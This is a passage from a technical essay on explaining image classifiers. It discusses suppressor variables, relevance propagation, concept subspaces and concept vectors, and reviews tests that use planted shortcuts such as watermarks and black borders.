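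Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large the suppressor's weight should be. Their model has one informative feature and one suppressor, whose noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ respectively and correlation c. The best classifier gives the suppressor −c·s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's and has the opposite sign.

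They then derived the results of common explanation methods for this classifier. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and the usual version of Shapley values all give the suppressor some importance. Their formula for integrated gradients mistakenly contains squared feature values. The gradient of a linear model is constant, so the correct value is the feature's weight times its change from the baseline, which leads to the same conclusion. Measuring the loss of accuracy after removing a feature also gives the suppressor importance, so a removal test would not expose the misreading. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance all used the correlations in the data as well as the model.

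The 2021 study tested many of these methods on artificial pictures of 8 × 8 pixels. The class determined the brightness of two blobs on the left side. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures, trained linear classifiers and scored each method on how well it ranked the pixels related to the class above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values scored only about 0.6. The covariance method by Haufe and colleagues came close to 1.

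A defender of contributions can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class in the data, while a contribution describes the model. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. Their criterion can also miss features that the model uses only in combination. In the earlier example where the output depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, each feature on its own is unrelated to the output, although the model needs all of them.

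The reply is right about what a contribution measures, but it doesn't support the conclusion that most readers want to draw. The −9 describes neuron 2 correctly but is misleading about bright light. It is unclear how often this happens at the last layer of real image classifiers. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between applications. A network may also cancel much of the noise in earlier layers.

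### What the last layer cannot show

The contributions depend only on φ and w. Two networks with the same final layer could give a zebra picture the same feature vector, even if one computes the "stripes" concept from the animal's coat and the other from the dry grass around it. Their contributions would then be identical.

The example pictures give some evidence of what activates a concept. If the fifty pictures that activate it most strongly all show stripes, coincidence is unlikely. But if they also all show dry grass, we can't tell from them which of the two activated the concept. A name that usually fits can also be wrong for a particular picture. In the "barbershop" error from the section on removal tests, a concept for a sign was active although the picture contained no sign. To find out what produced an activation, we have to trace it back through the earlier layers.

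### Passing relevance back through chosen channels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of a class and hands it back from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the activation of input i times its weight, and z_j is the sum of these products. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs added 3 and 1 to its sum, the inputs receive 6 and 2. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer.

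In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) add a mask to this procedure. At a chosen layer, they keep the relevance of one channel, set that of all the others to zero and propagate it back to the pixels. This gives a heatmap for that channel alone, with values that sum to the channel's contribution. Masks at several layers also show which lower channels a channel's relevance comes from, information that the final layer does not contain. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a channel for "animal on branch" got much of its relevance from lower channels for horizontal wood and for colourful feathers.

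Achtibat and colleagues also choose as examples the pictures in which a channel is most relevant to a given class. The usual choice is the pictures in which the channel is most active, but a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction.

In one picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a watermark. The most relevant channels there responded to white strokes, and the relevance-based examples showed that the network used them for written characters. After setting the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, the researchers concluded that the watermark had helped the prediction but had not decided it. So a positive contribution doesn't prove that the network would have failed without the concept.

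LRP traces a decision further back through the model than a concept decomposition does, but it still relies on assumptions. It has several rules for different kinds of layer, and the choice of rule affects the heatmap. For a linear model, its basic rule sets each input's relevance to its value times its weight, so suppressors get relevance here too.

### Choosing subspaces by relevance

Concept relevance propagation works with the network's existing channels. Chormai and colleagues use the same kind of filtering with subspaces, which they choose using both the activations and the model's response to them. Their response vector measures how strongly the output reacts to each activation. For each class, they collect activation and response vectors at 20 positions in each of 500 training images.

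Principal relevant component analysis, the simpler of their two methods, finds the directions with the highest average relevance. Ordinary principal component analysis takes the main eigenvectors of the average of aaᵀ, where a is an activation vector. Principal relevant component analysis instead uses the average of acᵀ + caᵀ, where c is the response vector, so it can ignore a direction along which activations vary a lot but which has no effect on the output.

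At the last layer, the method yields at most two useful directions, because the response vector is w for every picture and the matrix therefore has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. One direction has a positive average contribution and the other a negative one. Any direction at right angles to both contributes nothing to any picture. At earlier layers, the response vector changes from picture to picture, so the method can yield more directions.

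The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the whole space into several subspaces at right angles to one another. It starts from a random division and improves it step by step. The aim is for each subspace to have very high relevance in some pictures, which encourages it to specialise, and for no subspace to end up with almost no relevance.

Chormai and colleagues tested the result by making a heatmap for each of four subspaces. They then removed the most relevant patches of all four heatmaps in parallel and filled the gaps from their surroundings. The scores summarise the network's output during the removal, and lower scores are better.

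| Subspaces | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet18, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Groups of neurons matched to labelled concepts | 3.36 | – |
| Directions from Interpretable Basis Decomposition | – | 2.57 |
| Chosen by activation alone | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| Chosen by activation and response | 2.81 | 2.16 |

Most of the improvement over random subspaces came from the activations, and the model's response added less. On a third network, NFNet-F0, the response made no difference (1.96 with and without it). For ResNet18, choosing by activation and response improved on activation alone by only 0.24, which is less than the largest error bar, 0.40. So choosing concepts by relevance seems to help, but not by much on this test. The test also rewards subspaces for highlighting different places, whether or not the network computes those parts separately.

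### Projecting relevance onto a concept vector

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, start from a concept the user names, such as "wheel". They learn a vector for it from labelled pictures and run LRP back to the vector's layer. They then project the relevance onto the vector and pass only the projection back to the pixels. They applied this to two object-detection networks.

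The projection breaks additivity, as they acknowledge. In the running example, the relevances of the three neurons are 11, 4 and −2. An orthogonal projection onto c2 turns them into 5.88, 7.84 and 0. These sum to 13.72, which is more than the logit of 13, and c1 would get another 11. The heatmaps can show where relevance along a concept vector comes from, but their totals are not shares of the score.

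The study's findings about concept vectors are more useful. When the researchers sorted pictures by how much of the relevance lay along the "wheel" vector, pictures with similar values showed wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar kinds of vehicle. They doubt that such a vector represents wheels in general. It may represent a particular view of a wheel together with its usual surroundings.

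They also compared ways of learning the vector. Vectors trained on outlines of the concept gave the best-placed heatmaps for most concepts. Vectors based on the covariance between activations and concept labels, which apply the idea of Haufe and colleagues to concepts, tended to also highlight the rest of the object and the background. Using covariance removes noise unrelated to the concept, but the vector then also includes anything that usually appears with the concept. If every zebra picture shows dry grass, a "stripes" vector learned this way will include dry grass.

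In one application, vectors for surfboards, skis and stop signs received positive relevance when the network detected a person. Motzkus and colleagues conclude that the network uses these objects to detect people. Another possible explanation is that the "surfboard" vector partly represents people, because most surfboards in photographs have a person on or near them.

### One direction, several properties

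Achtibat and colleagues found a mixed concept in the network that relied on the watermark. One of the watermark channels was relevant to many other classes, including "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose training pictures contain similar watermarks. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. The label "watermark" would therefore be accurate for only some classes, and removing the channel could make the network worse at recognising classes that use it legitimately.

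Subspaces have the same problem. Chormai and colleagues identified a subspace that responded to Chinese characters printed across pictures of the class "carton", but it also contained contributions unrelated to the characters, especially negative ones.

One reasonable defence is to name concepts separately for each class, using examples in which the concept was relevant to that class. This would distinguish the puma's whiskers from the watermark on a can opener, but it wouldn't separate properties that occur together within a class, such as stripes and dry grass.

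### Tests with a known answer

A stronger test is to plant a feature, so that the researchers know what the network should be using. Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. For each explanation method, they showed 25 people explanations of pictures with the border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction, which people could guess correctly half the time.

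| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The concept explanations were the most useful, although participants found them the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident. Even with concept explanations, people blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. The experiment scored people's judgements rather than the relevance values. Participants were also told which feature to look for, which a user searching for an unknown shortcut doesn't know.

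The carton experiment by Chormai and colleagues comes closer to testing the contributions. They ranked pictures by the relevance of the character subspace, which placed a picture with characters above one without them about 91% of the time, compared with 84% for an older method that clusters whole heatmaps. They then added characters to a quarter of the pictures of similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered the network's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance (the amount above its average for the class) from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

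The subtraction recovered more than half of the lost 6 points, which suggests the contribution was roughly right, at least for one shortcut in one class that the researchers already knew about. If the subtracted amount had matched the characters' effect exactly, we would expect nearly all of the lost points to return. Retraining the last layer on pictures with added characters recovered 4.8 points, but it required knowing about the shortcut and making such pictures.

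Artificial data allow stricter scoring. In the earlier test, for example, Doumanoglou and colleagues built features as sums of fixed directions and recovered the known concept amounts. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) fit a linear model around each input to a non-linear model, then convert its weights with the covariance idea. Their method scores pixels rather than concepts. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial pictures, it gave less importance to irrelevant features than other methods did.

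None of these experiments compares the size of a concept's contribution in a trained image classifier with a known true value. A simple test would be to add a watermark to a picture and compute the contributions again. With fixed, linearly independent concepts, the changes in the contributions and the residual must add up to the change in the logit. If the logit rises by 5 and the "watermark" concept accounts for 4.8 of that, the concept's name is probably right. If "watermark" accounts for only 1 and "cardboard" for 4, the name "watermark" is misleading, even if the concept's example pictures look convincing.

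The same comparison can reveal a suppressor. From the dim zebra to the bright one, neuron 1's contribution rises by 8, neuron 2's falls by 8, and the logit stays at 4. Brightness and watermarks suit this test because they are easy to change on their own. Removing a zebra's stripes without altering anything else in the picture is much harder.
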